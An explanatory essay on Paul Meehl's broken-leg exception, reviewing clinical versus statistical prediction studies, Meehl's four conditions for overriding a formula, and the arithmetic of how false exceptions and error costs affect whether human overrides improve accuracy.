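# The broken-leg exception: when a person should set a formula's prediction aside

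## The broken-leg example and the dispute it comes from

The broken-leg exception is an argument about when a person should set aside a statistical formula's prediction. It comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) made the rivalry between expert judgment and formulas a central question of applied psychology. The University of Minnesota's *Published Books* page lists a 1996 paperback with a new preface by Meehl and a later edition that was in print as of 2013.

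In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), Meehl imagines a sociologist with an equation that predicts, from facts such as age and occupation, whether a person will go to the cinema on a certain night. The equation gives a probability of .90 for Professor X, but the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible sociologist would drop the .90 and expect him to stay at home. The details vary between tellings. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, retells the 1954 version, in which a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. In Grove and Meehl (1996), *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the probability is .84 and the professor is in a hip cast.

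The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare for its builder to have included them. A broken-leg cue is a rare fact that is absent from the formula and is enough to make its prediction for a particular case almost certainly wrong. Grove and Meehl thought such facts matter despite their rarity, because a wrong guess matters to the patient it concerns, and because there may be a great many different rare facts that together affect a sizable group of patients.

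### Two ways of combining the facts

Meehl asked only how someone should combine a set of facts about a person (test scores, life history, interview ratings, nurses' notes) to predict what that person will do. In clinical judgment, people weigh the facts in their heads, often after discussing the case in a committee or case conference. A formula combines them by a fixed rule, so the same facts always produce the same prediction.

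The facts used in a formula can be highly subjective. Grove and Meehl describe a scale that Wittman built in 1941 to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of its 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions, including whether a patient's character was more "anal" or more "oral". The scale predicted correctly for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve. The psychiatric staff, who made their prognoses at a conference before treatment began, were correct for 52% and 49% of these groups, respectively.

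Some psychologists objected in principle to applying group statistics to one person. In a 1942 passage that Recht quotes, Gordon Allport considered a delinquent from a group in which 80% reoffend. Allport argued that this delinquent does not have an 80% chance of reoffending, because he is certain either to reoffend or not to, and that we could tell which if we knew his life fully. Grove and Meehl reply with an example of Russian roulette. A prisoner must choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with one live round and the other with five. Even though he will play only once, he would be foolish to think the choice makes no difference.

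Some people object more mildly that the two methods complement each other and that good practitioners use both. This is true enough in research, where a clinician's experience can suggest new facts to add to a formula, but not when a decision is due. Grove and Meehl give the example of Jones, an applicant to dental school. The equation predicts that he will succeed, but the admissions committee has studied the same information and expects him to struggle. The school cannot both admit and reject him. Such disagreements are common, and anyone who lets the committee overrule the equation needs to know which is right more often when they disagree.

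Research on that question relies on a handful of terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Any fixed rule that turns recorded facts into a prediction, from a points table to a trained statistical model; also called actuarial or mechanical prediction | One point for each favourable fact about a prisoner, added up to predict success on parole |
| Clinical judgment | A prediction by a person who combines the facts in his or her head, in any profession | A parole board reads a prisoner's file, discusses it and expects him to reoffend |
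| Override | A person's decision to replace the formula's prediction or recommendation in a particular case | A probation officer moves a man from "low risk" to "high risk" |
| Private information | Facts available to the person deciding but not to the formula | The doctor's news about the professor's leg |
| Base rate | How often an outcome or a cue occurs in the whole group of cases | If 30 of every 100 parolees reoffend, the base rate of reoffending is 30% |
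| AUC (area under the curve) | The chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen case with the outcome above one without it; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | With an AUC of 0.70, a risk score ranks the parolee who reoffends above the one who does not in about 70 of 100 such pairs |

### What the comparisons found

The earliest comparison known to Grove and Meehl is a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each man, Burgess counted how many of 21 favourable factors applied, without weighting them. By Recht's account, the count was correct for 86% of the men it marked as likely to succeed and 51% of those it marked as likely to fail. One prison psychiatrist scored 85% and 30%, and another 80% and 51%. Grove and Meehl's summary of the study gives the psychiatrists a slight edge in predicting success. The psychiatrists also made no prediction for a sizable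 fraction of the men, whereas the count produced one for everyone.

Experts with extra information did not predict better than a formula either. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from only an aptitude test and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus an interviewer's notes, further tests of aptitude, interests and personality, an eight-page form about the student's background and an interview of their own. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

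Meehl's 1954 book gathered about 20 such studies. He counted one as favouring the clinicians, but a correction published the next year showed it was a tie. By his 1957 article there were 27 comparisons, of which 17 favoured the formula, 10 came out about equal and none favoured the clinician. This record made the cinema example important. If formulas do at least as well as experts almost everywhere, an expert needs a special reason to depart from one, and a broken leg is a very strong reason.

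Later evidence largely agreed with the earlier findings. In 2000, Grove and four colleagues published a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), whose main results Grove and Meehl had reported in 1996. The team looked for studies published in English since the 1920s that compared at least one human prediction of health or behaviour with at least one mechanical prediction for the same people. They found 136, containing 617 separate comparisons, and took the median difference within each study as its result. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as a hit rate of 60% against 50%. On that test, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 showed about equal accuracy and 8 favoured the clinician.

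Recht gives slightly different shares for the 2000 version: 46% for the formula, 48% about equal and under 6% for the clinician. Out of 136 studies, that is 63, 65 and 8, so one study seems to have been reclassified. He also puts the threshold for a win at about five percentage points, half what Grove and Meehl's illustration implies.

The eight wins for clinicians had no field or profession in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to a combination of chance and the clinicians' extra information, and found that neither training nor experience made much difference. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an appraisal of Meehl's work in the *Journal of Clinical Psychology*, likewise concluded that his early verdict had held up extremely well.

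### What the comparisons did not test

In the typical study, a clinician and a formula each predicted every case. Seeing the formula's prediction first and rarely correcting it is a different task. The meta-analysis left out some comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgment on cases they found hard, because skipping those cases would have given them an unfair advantage. But a person who overrides a formula only when sure is doing something rather similar, because they leave the other cases to the formula.

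Grove and Meehl nonetheless concluded from the record that clinicians' departures from the formula tend to be mistakes. Where clinician and formula agree, their hit rates are identical. If clinicians were right more often than not in the remaining cases, they would be more accurate overall, and they are not. Grove and Meehl argued that clinicians miss this because they remember the true exceptions, in which a broken-leg cue was present and the formula erred because of it, but forget the ordinary cases that they wrongly treated as exceptions.

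The inference is sound for disagreements taken as a whole. It is weaker for broken legs in particular, as Grove and Meehl went on to say, because clinicians also depart from a formula by giving the same facts poorer weights and applying those weights inconsistently. Suppose that a clinician and a formula disagree about 20 cases out of 100, each with a yes-or-no outcome. In 4 of the 20, the clinician has spotted what looks like a broken leg, and is right in 3. In the other 16, the clinician has weighed the usual facts differently, and is right in 6. The formula is right in 11 of the 20 disagreements and the clinician in 9, but the broken-leg overrides were still worth making. If only those overrides were forbidden, the clinician would be right in 7 of the 20 instead of 9.

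Grove and Meehl thought this pattern was possible but knew of no study that had looked for it. If research confirmed it, they wrote, clinicians should learn that they generally do worse than the equation and should set a high threshold for overriding it. The comparative studies therefore give good reason, in general, to distrust an expert who disagrees with a formula, but they don't show how well experts do when they disagree only because of rare and obvious facts.

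### Why formulas win on averages

Recht, in his reassessment of Meehl, argues that the outcome of these contests owes a great deal to the way researchers score them. Let *x* stand for the recorded facts about a person and *y* for the outcome, 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Everyone with the same *x* receives the same prediction *p(x)*, and a scoring rule *S(p, y)* grades each prediction. Write *q* for the share of people with facts *x* who have the outcome, *n* for the number of such people and *N* for the number of people overall. The average score is then the sum, over all the different values of *x*, of

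(*n*/*N*) × [*q* · *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) · *S*(*p*, 0)].

Once the scoring rule is fixed, the best prediction for each group depends only on *q*. Under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between *p* and *y*, the best prediction is *q*. If people with Professor X's recorded traits go to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, someone who knows only those traits will score best on average by predicting .90 for each of them. This is why Recht claims that statistical rules beat clinical intuition "almost by definition".

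The derivation describes only the best possible rule for a given set of facts, and an actual formula may fall well short of it. Recht himself says this can happen when data are missing, when the facts are uninformative, or when the population changes faster than anyone updates the formula. In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had more data than the formula and still did not predict more accurately. His algebra cannot explain that result because it assumes that both have the same data.

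It also doesn't count against the broken-leg exception, because the broken leg is not in *x*. If we add it to *x*, professors with broken legs form their own group, in which *q* is close to zero and so is the best prediction. By the same mathematics, a sociologist who has this private information from the doctor should discard the .90.

Recht's point does matter for how much credit such an override gets. Suppose Professor X has a broken leg on one Friday in a thousand. A prediction of .90 on that Friday incurs a Brier penalty of .81, but averaged over all thousand Fridays, the penalty is .00081. The skill of someone who avoids it will barely show in a comparison of averages. Recht objects that for the person affected by a decision, the effect on the individual matters more than the effect on the average. Meehl answered, in a passage of the 1954 book that Recht quotes, that clinicians may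 well notice unusual things, but once one of them has made a definite guess "we can check up on him actuarially". Someone can record how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different.

In 1957, Meehl pointed out that practitioners have no formula for most tasks and must use their own judgment. When a formula exists and a practitioner disagrees with it about a case, he advised overruling the formula if the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. He set four conditions that separate a broken leg from an ordinary clinical hunch, and he expected few hunches to meet them.

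## When a rare fact justifies setting the formula aside

A formula may leave out a fact for at least three reasons. The fact may be so rare that the formula's builder saw few or no examples of it. It may appear often in case files, but only in notes and reports that nobody turned into a variable. Or nobody may have written it down. All three reasons apply to the professor's broken leg, because fractures are rare, the sociologist had no variable for them, and this one happened after he had collected his data.

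Sometimes the person who built a formula tried a fact and dropped it because it added no predictive value beyond the other facts. Anyone who overrides the formula because of that fact is putting back something there was a reason, based on the data, to leave out.

### Facts too rare to count

Meehl's sociologist has 500 cases to build his equation and another 250 to check it. If one person in 1,000 has a broken leg on any given night, the chance that none of the 750 has one is .999⁷⁵⁰, or about 47%. The chance that exactly one does is 35%, and the chance that two or more do is 17%. A single example would hardly help, because that person might have stayed at home for some other reason. The sociologist would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing even one broken leg, and about 30,000 to expect 30 of them.

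With enough data, the sociologist could account for broken legs, but there are many other rare facts. If 50 different cues each occur independently in one person in 1,000, about 5% of people have at least one. Someone who decides cases all day will therefore see rare facts regularly, but seldom the same one twice. Even ordinary facts can combine in so many ways that a dataset has no examples of some combinations. Grove and Meehl point out that ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 different kinds of person, and the sociologist's 750 cases could not include one of each.

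The more confident an accurate formula is, the fewer true exceptions there can be. If the formula gives a group of people a .90 chance of going to the cinema, and that figure is accurate, only 10% of them stay at home. Facts that make going almost impossible can therefore, together, apply to no more than about 10% of the group.

### Facts that nobody coded or recorded

When a fact is common but recorded only in free text, the remedy is to code it. Grove and Meehl observe that researchers can code anything that someone can record in a document. For example, to measure aggressiveness in juvenile delinquents, a researcher can list adjectives that mean roughly "aggressive" and count how often they appear in social workers' notes and informants' statements.

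A formula can include clinicians' impressions in the same way, as Wittman's electroshock scale did. Grove and Meehl accept that coding loses some of the flavour of a written case history, but they see no evidence in the comparative studies that what is lost improves prediction.

Coding cannot recover a fact that nobody recorded. The professor's file doesn't mention the broken leg, and the sociologist knows about it only because the doctor told him. A person's advantage over the formula is clearest in such cases, but it is also hardest to check afterwards unless the person writes down what they knew.

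### Why the sociologist can trust the leg

The sociologist is right to act on the professor's broken leg even if his data include no similar case. Meehl explains that the sociologist is using knowledge from outside the sample. A broken leg is one of many immobilizing injuries and illnesses, and going to the cinema is one of many activities that require a person to get about. People have seen immobilizing injuries prevent walks, shopping trips and days at work, so they have reason to expect a broken leg to prevent a trip to the cinema too.

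The step depends on choosing the right class. A man with a broken leg also belongs to the class of people with free time, who may go to the cinema more often than others. That class does not matter here, because free time only makes an outing more attractive, while a hip cast makes it nearly impossible. When all the competing influences are mild, it is much harder to say which class to base the prediction on.

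### Meehl's four conditions

In the 1957 article, Meehl compared the professor with a psychiatric patient called Jones (not the dental-school applicant of the same name). Suppose a formula gives Jones a 75% chance of doing well in psychotherapy. His clinician disagrees because he believes Jones has a "mother problem" that will wreck the treatment. Meehl named four conditions that the broken leg meets, and the mother problem fails all of them.

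One condition is that the fact must be objective. Anyone who doubts the fracture can look at the X-ray. But the clinician infers the mother problem from what Jones says and how he says it, and a colleague who hears the same interview may infer something else.

The fact must also be a near-perfect predictor of the outcome. Almost nobody in a hip cast goes out to see a film, but many people who have had trouble with their mothers presumably do well in therapy.

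Meehl's third condition is that the fact's effect must not depend on other things about the person, which rules out interactions. A broken leg immobilizes a young chemist and an elderly historian alike. But the effect of a mother problem might depend on whether the therapist is a woman, or on how badly Jones wants to get better, so a clinician who has seen such a problem ruin one treatment can't assume it will ruin the next.

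Finally, the prediction must not rest on a doubtful theory. Everybody understands why a man in a cast stays at home. But to predict that Jones's therapy will fail because of his mother, the clinician needs a theory about how patients transfer childhood feelings to their therapists, and psychologists disagree about such theories.

The professor's case would also be less convincing if these conditions were not met. The sociologist would hesitate to set the formula aside if a student had only seen the professor limping, or if the injury were a sprained wrist.

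Some arithmetic shows why the fact and the link must both be nearly certain. Suppose that when the clinician sees a mother problem, he is right 70% of the time, and that 60% of patients who really have one do badly. Patients without one do badly about 25% of the time. The chance that Jones will do badly is then

.70 × .60 + .30 × .25 = .495.

The clinician has found something that almost doubles the risk, but the formula's prediction is still a very slightly better bet. If the sociologist is 99% sure that the professor has a broken leg and 99% sure that it would keep him at home, the same calculation gives a 98% chance that he stays there.

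Grove and Meehl later reduced the test to two conditions, that the fact is nearly certain and that its consequence is too. They wrote that ordinary predictions of behaviour meet neither condition. Their example of a career prediction that would be certain was deliberately bizarre: someone who scores 75 on repeated IQ tests, and who is also intellectually disabled by other criteria, will not earn a doctorate in theoretical physics.

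### When theory helps and when it misleads

Facts other than injuries can pass Meehl's test. In *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout mention a psychologist who built a formula to predict whether people convicted of child sexual abuse would reoffend. When they asked him about broken-leg cases, he agreed that a person should always correct the formula if it gives a dead offender any chance of reoffending.

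Bishop and Trout are more willing than Meehl's fourth condition might suggest to let an expert rely on theory, if the theory has a record of predicting successfully. Their example is a formula that predicts the extent of prostate cancer from the patient's age, a blood test, a pathologist's grading of tissue samples and an MRI scan. Doctors understand well why each of these except age helps to predict the extent of the disease. In a field like this, an expert who knows something the formula leaves out may have good grounds for overriding it. Bishop and Trout add that a new formula could probably use the same knowledge and do at least as well, so the expert's advantage is likely to be temporary.

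Where no such theory exists, people easily supply a story instead. Bishop and Trout recall that experts once blamed autism in young children on rejection by their mothers. The evidence was that parents of autistic children could readily remember times when they had not accepted their child. It was easy to imagine how rejection might lead to a child's social and emotional difficulties, but the explanation was wrong. The clinician's account of Jones is much like this one. It may be true, but the fact that he can easily tell it is not evidence for it.

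A case can also seem exceptional just because it is unfamiliar, even when nobody knows of a specific problem with the prediction. Bishop and Trout discuss the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a formula that researchers developed mainly on violent psychiatric patients in Canada and that later held up on other groups. Someone might need to decide whether to use it in India, where, as far as Bishop and Trout knew, nobody had tested it. The formula may well be less accurate there, but so may unaided judgment, and the person has to choose between them. For an important decision, Bishop and Trout recommend testing both on local cases first. If that is impossible, they would generally stay with the formula, because unfamiliarity alone does not show in which direction the formula errs or for whom.

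### The clinician's best reply

Jones's clinician still has a good argument. The formula itself predicts that 25 of every 100 patients like Jones will do badly, and Jones may be one of them. If colleagues object that nobody has counted how often a mother problem leads to failure, he can answer that he is using what philosophers call inductive probability, which measures how strongly the available evidence supports a claim and doesn't require a counted frequency.

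People rely on inductive probability all the time. Grove and Meehl describe a historian who studies state papers to learn how the First World War began. The historian assumes that people who want something tend to do what they believe will bring it about, and needs no statistical study to justify this. Meehl's sociologist similarly reasons without a table showing how often professors in casts go to the cinema.

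Counted frequencies have a difficulty of their own, because everyone belongs to many groups. Grove and Meehl's example is Meehl's chance of dying in the coming year. An actuary could start with the death rate for white men aged 75. The figure rises when the actuary learns that Meehl has a damaged heart valve, falls because he is not overweight, walks five miles a day and has given up smoking, and rises again because part of his heart is enlarged. Each figure is correct for the group it describes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group with enough cases to give a stable figure, but Grove and Meehl found this unsatisfactory because stability is a matter of degree. The clinician may therefore be right that 75% is the figure for too broad a group.

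*Clinical versus statistical prediction* praises Meehl for treating clinical reasoning even-handedly, and this reply deserves the same treatment. It refutes the claim that only a counted frequency can justify an override, but it does not show that Jones is one of the 25. Any of the 100 patients may be, so the clinician needs a fact that picks out the right ones. Calling his estimate an inductive probability does not make it a good estimate. Everyone who hears about the hip cast will give nearly the same probability for the professor, but two clinicians who hear the same interview might put Jones's chances at 20% and 70%. Keeping score of clinicians' guesses, as Meehl proposed, would help show whose estimates deserve trust.

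### Three patients like Jones

The clinician might look through his files for earlier patients who resembled Jones more closely. Suppose he finds three who seem to have had the same mother problem, and none of them did well. The observed success rate is zero, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0 to 71%. The upper limit is 71% because, at that true rate, the chance of three failures in a row is .29³, or about 2.5%, the usual cut-off at each end of such an interval.

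The interval ends just below the formula's 75%, so the three failures are some evidence against that figure. But they are compatible with a success rate of 60% or 70%, and at either rate the clinician should still expect Jones to do well. The upper end would fall below 50% only after six failures with no successes. If one patient in 100 has the problem, the clinician would have to search about 600 files to find six such patients.

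The way he found the three patients weakens the evidence further. If a feature has no bearing on therapy and the success rate is 75%, the chance that therapy fails for all three patients who share it is one in 64. A file may describe dozens of features. If a clinician compares Jones with past patients on 64 irrelevant features and finds three matches for each, he should expect one feature to show three failures by chance. The evidence would be stronger if he had picked out the mother problem before he knew how therapy had gone for those patients.

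He can combine the three cases with the formula, but the answer depends on how much weight he gives each. One simple method is to treat the formula's 75% as if it came from some number of earlier patients like Jones. If he treats it as worth 12 patients, of whom 9 did well, the three failures bring the total to 9 successes in 15, or 60%, and he should keep the formula's prediction. If he treats it as worth only 4 patients, of whom 3 did well, the total is 3 in 7, or 43%, and he should override it. He cannot determine the right weight from the files. It depends on whether the mother problem sets Jones apart from the patients the formula was based on, which he and his colleagues disagree about.

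### Writing the exception into the formula

When people can agree on an exception in advance, the formula's builder can include it. The sociologist could add a rule that predicts "stays at home" for anyone in a hip cast, regardless of the other facts about that person. He would base the rule on general knowledge, because his 750 cases are too few to estimate a weight for it.

Psychologists have long used something similar in the Cornell Index, a questionnaire that grew out of the screening of American recruits in the Second World War. *The Valuation of the Cornell Index with Freshman Students* (Mann, 1949) describes the civilian version, which has about 100 questions on matters such as fears, low moods and stomach trouble. The score is the number of answers that suggest a problem. Twelve are "stop" questions, considered so important that a single worrying answer calls for an interview.

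The total score alone could miss many people. In a trial of the index on 600 men with personality disturbances and 600 without, a threshold of 23 worrying answers identified only half of the disturbed men. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also send more healthy people for interviews. A stop question can catch someone with one grave symptom and few others, without lowering the threshold for everybody.

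A Cornell stop question sends the person to an interviewer, whereas the sociologist's extra line changes the prediction itself. An interview makes sense for a fact that is alarming but not decisive, because the interviewer can find out more. A fact should reverse the prediction automatically only if it comes close to meeting Meehl's four conditions. If Jones's clinician added "mother problem" to the formula as an item that automatically reverses the prediction, he would apply his doubtful theory to every patient who seemed to have such a problem.

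Bishop and Trout recommend building proven exceptions into a better formula, as long as it remains simple enough to use. They also worry that even a justified override may weaken a person's habit of following a successful formula. A stop item avoids this problem because making the exception is then part of following the formula.

No list of stop items can be complete. Bishop and Trout quote a 1989 article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, who noted that the range of events that might intervene is infinite. A line about hip casts does not cover a professor whose daughter has just gone into labour, or whose local cinema has burned down. It also fails for a professor in a cast if the doctor never tells anyone who fills in the form. And the line is itself a fixed rule with exceptions, since a professor in a cast may be able to see a film on the hospital ward. The sociologist could cover more cases by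 writing "anyone who cannot leave home" instead of "anyone in a hip cast", but then somebody would have to judge in each case who cannot leave home.

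## How false exceptions cancel true ones

People who may override a formula whenever a case looks exceptional will sometimes be wrong about which cases are exceptions. They correct one of the formula's errors each time they catch a true exception, but they may replace a correct prediction with a wrong one when they act on a false exception. For yes-or-no predictions, the net effect on accuracy follows from simple algebra.

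### The net effect of a power to override

Let *q* now stand for the share of all cases that are true exceptions, and *s* for the share of those that the person catches. The formula's yes-or-no prediction is wrong in every true exception, so reversing the prediction corrects it. Catching true exceptions therefore raises accuracy by *qs*.

The other cases, a share of 1 − *q*, are ordinary. The formula is right in a share *a* of them, and the person wrongly overrides a share *f*. When the formula was right, the override creates an error. When the formula was wrong anyway, the override corrects it by luck. The net loss is (1 − *q*)*f* multiplied by *a* − (1 − *a*), or 2*a* − 1, so the change in accuracy is

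*qs* − (1 − *q*)*f*(2*a* − 1).

Suppose a formula predicts whether each of 10,000 patients will do well in therapy, and 1% of them are true exceptions. Clinicians catch 80% of these, which corrects 80 errors. They also mistake 5% of the 9,900 ordinary cases for exceptions, and so reverse another 495 predictions. If the formula is right in 75% of ordinary cases, these reversals undo about 371 correct predictions and fix about 124 wrong ones, a net loss of about 248. Overall, there are about 168 fewer correct predictions, and accuracy falls from 74.3% to 72.6%.

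These clinicians notice four out of five true exceptions and leave 19 out of 20 ordinary cases alone, yet their patients would get better predictions if nobody could override the formula. The clinicians may find this hard to believe, because they can point to about 204 patients for whom they were right and the formula was wrong. As the nineteenth-century logician Jevons wrote, in a line Grove and Meehl quote, "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss". Most of the clinicians' hits were also luck, since only 80 of the 204 patients were true exceptions.

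### Why rarity matters so much

The clinicians do badly mainly because true exceptions are so rare. Someone who called all 10,000 patients ordinary would be right about 9,900. The clinicians classify only 9,485 correctly, counting the 80 exceptions they catch and the 9,405 ordinary patients they leave alone. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, applied this kind of reasoning to psychological tests, arguing that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than a psychologist could make from the base rates alone.

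*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that Meehl and Rosen also noticed their colleagues confusing a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy. Sensitivity is the chance that a patient with a given condition shows the sign, and predictive accuracy is the chance that a patient who shows the sign has the condition. The clinicians' sensitivity to true exceptions is 80%, but only 80 of their 575 overrides are true exceptions, so their feeling that a case is special has a predictive accuracy of about 14%.

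According to the same article, later experiments often found that people ignored base rates. Other researchers found that people made some use of base rates, but only when the experimenter supplied them, and that even irrelevant ones then swayed their judgments. A clinician considering an override seldom has anyone to supply the base rate of true exceptions.

If 5% of the patients were true exceptions, the same clinicians would correct 400 errors and introduce about 238 by acting on false exceptions, for a net gain of about 162 correct predictions. They would break even if about 3% of patients were true exceptions. An override policy that works well in one clinic may therefore do harm in another with equally skilled staff, because true exceptions are rarer there.

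A feature can also look exceptional because nobody has checked how common it is among other cases. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a trial Dawes ran on psychology graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. He told the other committee members that they would see only applicants who had passed a statistical screening, but he also included some who had failed it and seemed to have a particular strength that their grades and test scores did not reflect. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. Every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength was matched by another above it with a comparable one.

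### How many overrides must be true exceptions

The gain and the loss are equal when

*f* = *qs* / [(1 − *q*)(2*a* − 1)].

In the example, this is .008/(.99 × .50), or about 1.6%. The clinicians break even if they make about 160 false exceptions for the 80 true ones they catch, which means one override in three is a true exception.

That share depends only on the formula's accuracy in ordinary cases. If a share *t* of the overrides are true exceptions, the average override gains *t* from true exceptions and loses (1 − *t*)(2*a* − 1) from false ones. The gain and loss are equal when *t* = (2*a* − 1)/(2*a*). In the table, *q* is 1% and *s* is 80% throughout.

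| Formula's accuracy in ordinary cases (*a*) | Highest share of ordinary cases that people can wrongly override without lowering accuracy (*f*) | Lowest share of overrides that must be true exceptions (*t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.0% | 17%, or one in six |
| 75% | 1.6% | 33%, or one in three |
| 90% | 1.0% | 44%, or four in nine |
| 99% | 0.8% | 49%, or nearly half |

A false exception does more harm when the formula is more accurate. If the formula is right 75% of the time, each false exception loses half a correct prediction on average, and at 90% it loses four-fifths of one. If the clinicians still overrode the formula in 5% of ordinary cases, but it was right in 90% of them, the number of correct predictions would fall by 316 instead of 168.

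With *a* = 75%, overrides break even when only one in three is a true exception, because clinicians are also right by luck in some of the false ones. At that point they make 240 overrides and are right in the 80 true exceptions and 40 of the 160 false ones, which is half of the total. In general, when both kinds of error are equally serious, overrides raise accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Grove and Meehl's argument about disagreements between clinicians and formulas rests on the same rule.

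This makes it easier to keep score of overrides, as Meehl proposed. A clinic only has to count how often the formula was wrong, without settling which overrides were true exceptions. The count can mislead when the override changes the outcome. Dawes and colleagues discuss this objection to a study of violence on a psychiatric ward, where staff who expected a patient to become violent might have taken precautions that prevented it. They reply that critics have to invent a new explanation like this for each study and have no data to support it. This fairly answers someone who wants to dismiss the whole literature, but a clinic checking its own overrides still has to deal with the problem.

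### What the calculation assumes

The algebra assumes that the formula is wrong in every true exception. In practice, the cue a person acts on may not be quite decisive. If the formula is wrong in a share *c* of the cases with the cue, overriding one of them gains an average of 2*c* − 1 correct predictions. For a hip cast, *c* might be 98%, so overriding 80 cases would gain about 77 correct predictions. If *c* were only 70%, the gain would be 32, which leaves much less to offset the losses from false exceptions.

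The algebra also assumes that the formula is right as often in false exceptions as in ordinary cases generally. But clinicians might override mostly when the formula is close to undecided. If it were right in only 55% of the 495 ordinary cases they override, those overrides would cause a net loss of about 50 correct predictions, and overall accuracy would still rise by about 30 cases. If clinicians tended to override when the formula was especially reliable, they would do more damage than in the original example.

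Research on how clinicians combine facts gives the assumption some support. Dawes and colleagues describe a method that splits a person's judgments into three parts: random inconsistency, a part that a weighted sum of the recorded facts can reproduce, and a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition or an eye for patterns. Studies have repeatedly found that the remainder is unrelated to accuracy. This suggests that people who depart from a weighted sum without new facts don't pick out the cases in which it errs. The finding is little evidence about people with private information, since the method covers only judgments made from facts a researcher has coded.

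Dawes and colleagues report that in a few experiments where people saw a formula's output and could depart from it, they did worse than the formula alone. In a 1986 study, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to judge which baseball players had won a Most Valuable Player award. They told participants, correctly, that choosing the player whose team finished higher in the league would be right 70% of the time. Following this rule every time would have given 14 correct answers. Participants who knew a lot about baseball and those who knew little both averaged fewer than 14, and the knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they followed the rule less often.

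The knowledgeable participants may have been more likely to remember some of the winners, and remembering a winner is as good a reason to drop the rule as a broken leg. If they did remember some, their other departures from the rule more than cancelled the benefit. But the researchers measured expertise with a test of baseball rules and terminology, which differs considerably from professional experience. In an earlier study by Goldberg, experts who received a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis on a personality test also judged less accurately than the rule did. Dawes and colleagues say that few settings have been studied.

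### When one error is worse than the other

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose instead that a formula predicts which emergency patients with chest pain are having a heart attack, and that the hospital admits those whose predicted risk is above 50%. Suppose also that sending home a patient who is having a heart attack is nine times as bad as admitting one who is not. For a patient with risk *p*, the expected harm is 9*p* from sending them home and 1 − *p* from admitting them, so admission is better whenever *p* is above 10%.

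Suppose that a doctor admits 100 patients whom the formula would have sent home, and 20 of them turn out to be having heart attacks. She makes 80 errors where the formula would have made 20, but her overrides are still justified because a missed heart attack counts as nine times as bad as a needless admission. Sending all 100 home would have done 20 × 9 = 180 units of harm, compared with 80 from the needless admissions.

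Weighing the errors this way makes overrides in the other direction much harder to justify. If the doctor sends home patients whom the formula would admit, she has to be right in more than 90% of those cases, compared with more than half if both errors were equally bad. Anyone who defends overrides because missed harms are worse has to accept this stricter standard for overrides that withhold help.

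### Putting the costs into the formula

A defender of formulas can reply that the hospital chose the wrong threshold. If a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as a needless admission, the hospital should admit everyone whose estimated risk is above 10%. If the formula had put the doctor's 100 patients at 20%, the hospital would have admitted all of them under the lower threshold without her help.

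The reply is strong because, under a bad threshold, even overrides that involve no insight can look valuable. Suppose the 495 false exceptions were all chest-pain patients whom the formula would have sent home, a quarter of them wrongly. Admitting them would catch about 124 heart attacks, worth 1,114 on the same scale, but would also cause 371 needless admissions. The doctors would have achieved a large benefit by choosing patients at random. A hospital should therefore set the threshold properly before it credits anyone's judgment with the improvement.

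The choice of threshold can matter more than the predictions when outcomes are hard to predict. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania, in which about 25% of parolees failed within a year. A model based on the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of only .22 with the outcome. With a correlation that low, the model's risk estimates would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points around the average of 25%. Very few parolees would have an estimated risk above 50%, so a board that cared only about accuracy would predict success for almost everyone. It would be right about 75% of the time, which it could achieve using the base rate alone. If the board instead predicted failure for anyone with a risk above 10%, it would predict failure for almost everyone.

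The parole interviewers would not have helped to choose among these men. They had access to the facts in the model, but their ratings predicted none of the outcomes. The highest correlation between a rating and an outcome was .06.

Once the threshold is right, an override needs a fact that moves the patient's risk across it, and that fact can be much weaker than a broken leg. Suppose the threshold is 10% and the formula puts a patient's risk at 6%. If the doctor learns something that reliably triples the risk, to 18%, she should admit him, although he is probably not having a heart attack. Meehl's demand for a near-perfect predictor makes sense when a fact has to reverse a confident prediction and both errors are about equally harmful, but it is too strict for a patient just below the threshold. The doctor still has to be right about the fact and its effect, and more than one in ten of the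 patients she admits despite the formula's prediction must really be having a heart attack.

A single threshold also cannot account for unrecorded differences between patients in how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If a patient lives alone and hours from the nearest hospital, sending him home by mistake might be 20 times as bad as admitting him needlessly, in which case he should be admitted if his risk is above about 5%. A doctor who knows this could accept the formula's estimate of 7% as accurate and still override its recommendation to send him home.

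## How people notice, miss and misweigh unusual facts

To correct a formula's prediction in a true exception, a person has to notice the unusual fact, recognise that it is decisive, and move far enough from the prediction. Someone who notices 70% of broken-leg cues and recognises 80% of those as decisive will catch only 56% of true exceptions. To catch 80%, like the clinicians in the therapy example, a person who is equally good at noticing and judging would have to get each step right about 89% of the time. If the prediction is a number, such as next month's sales, the person may catch the exception but correct the number by too little.

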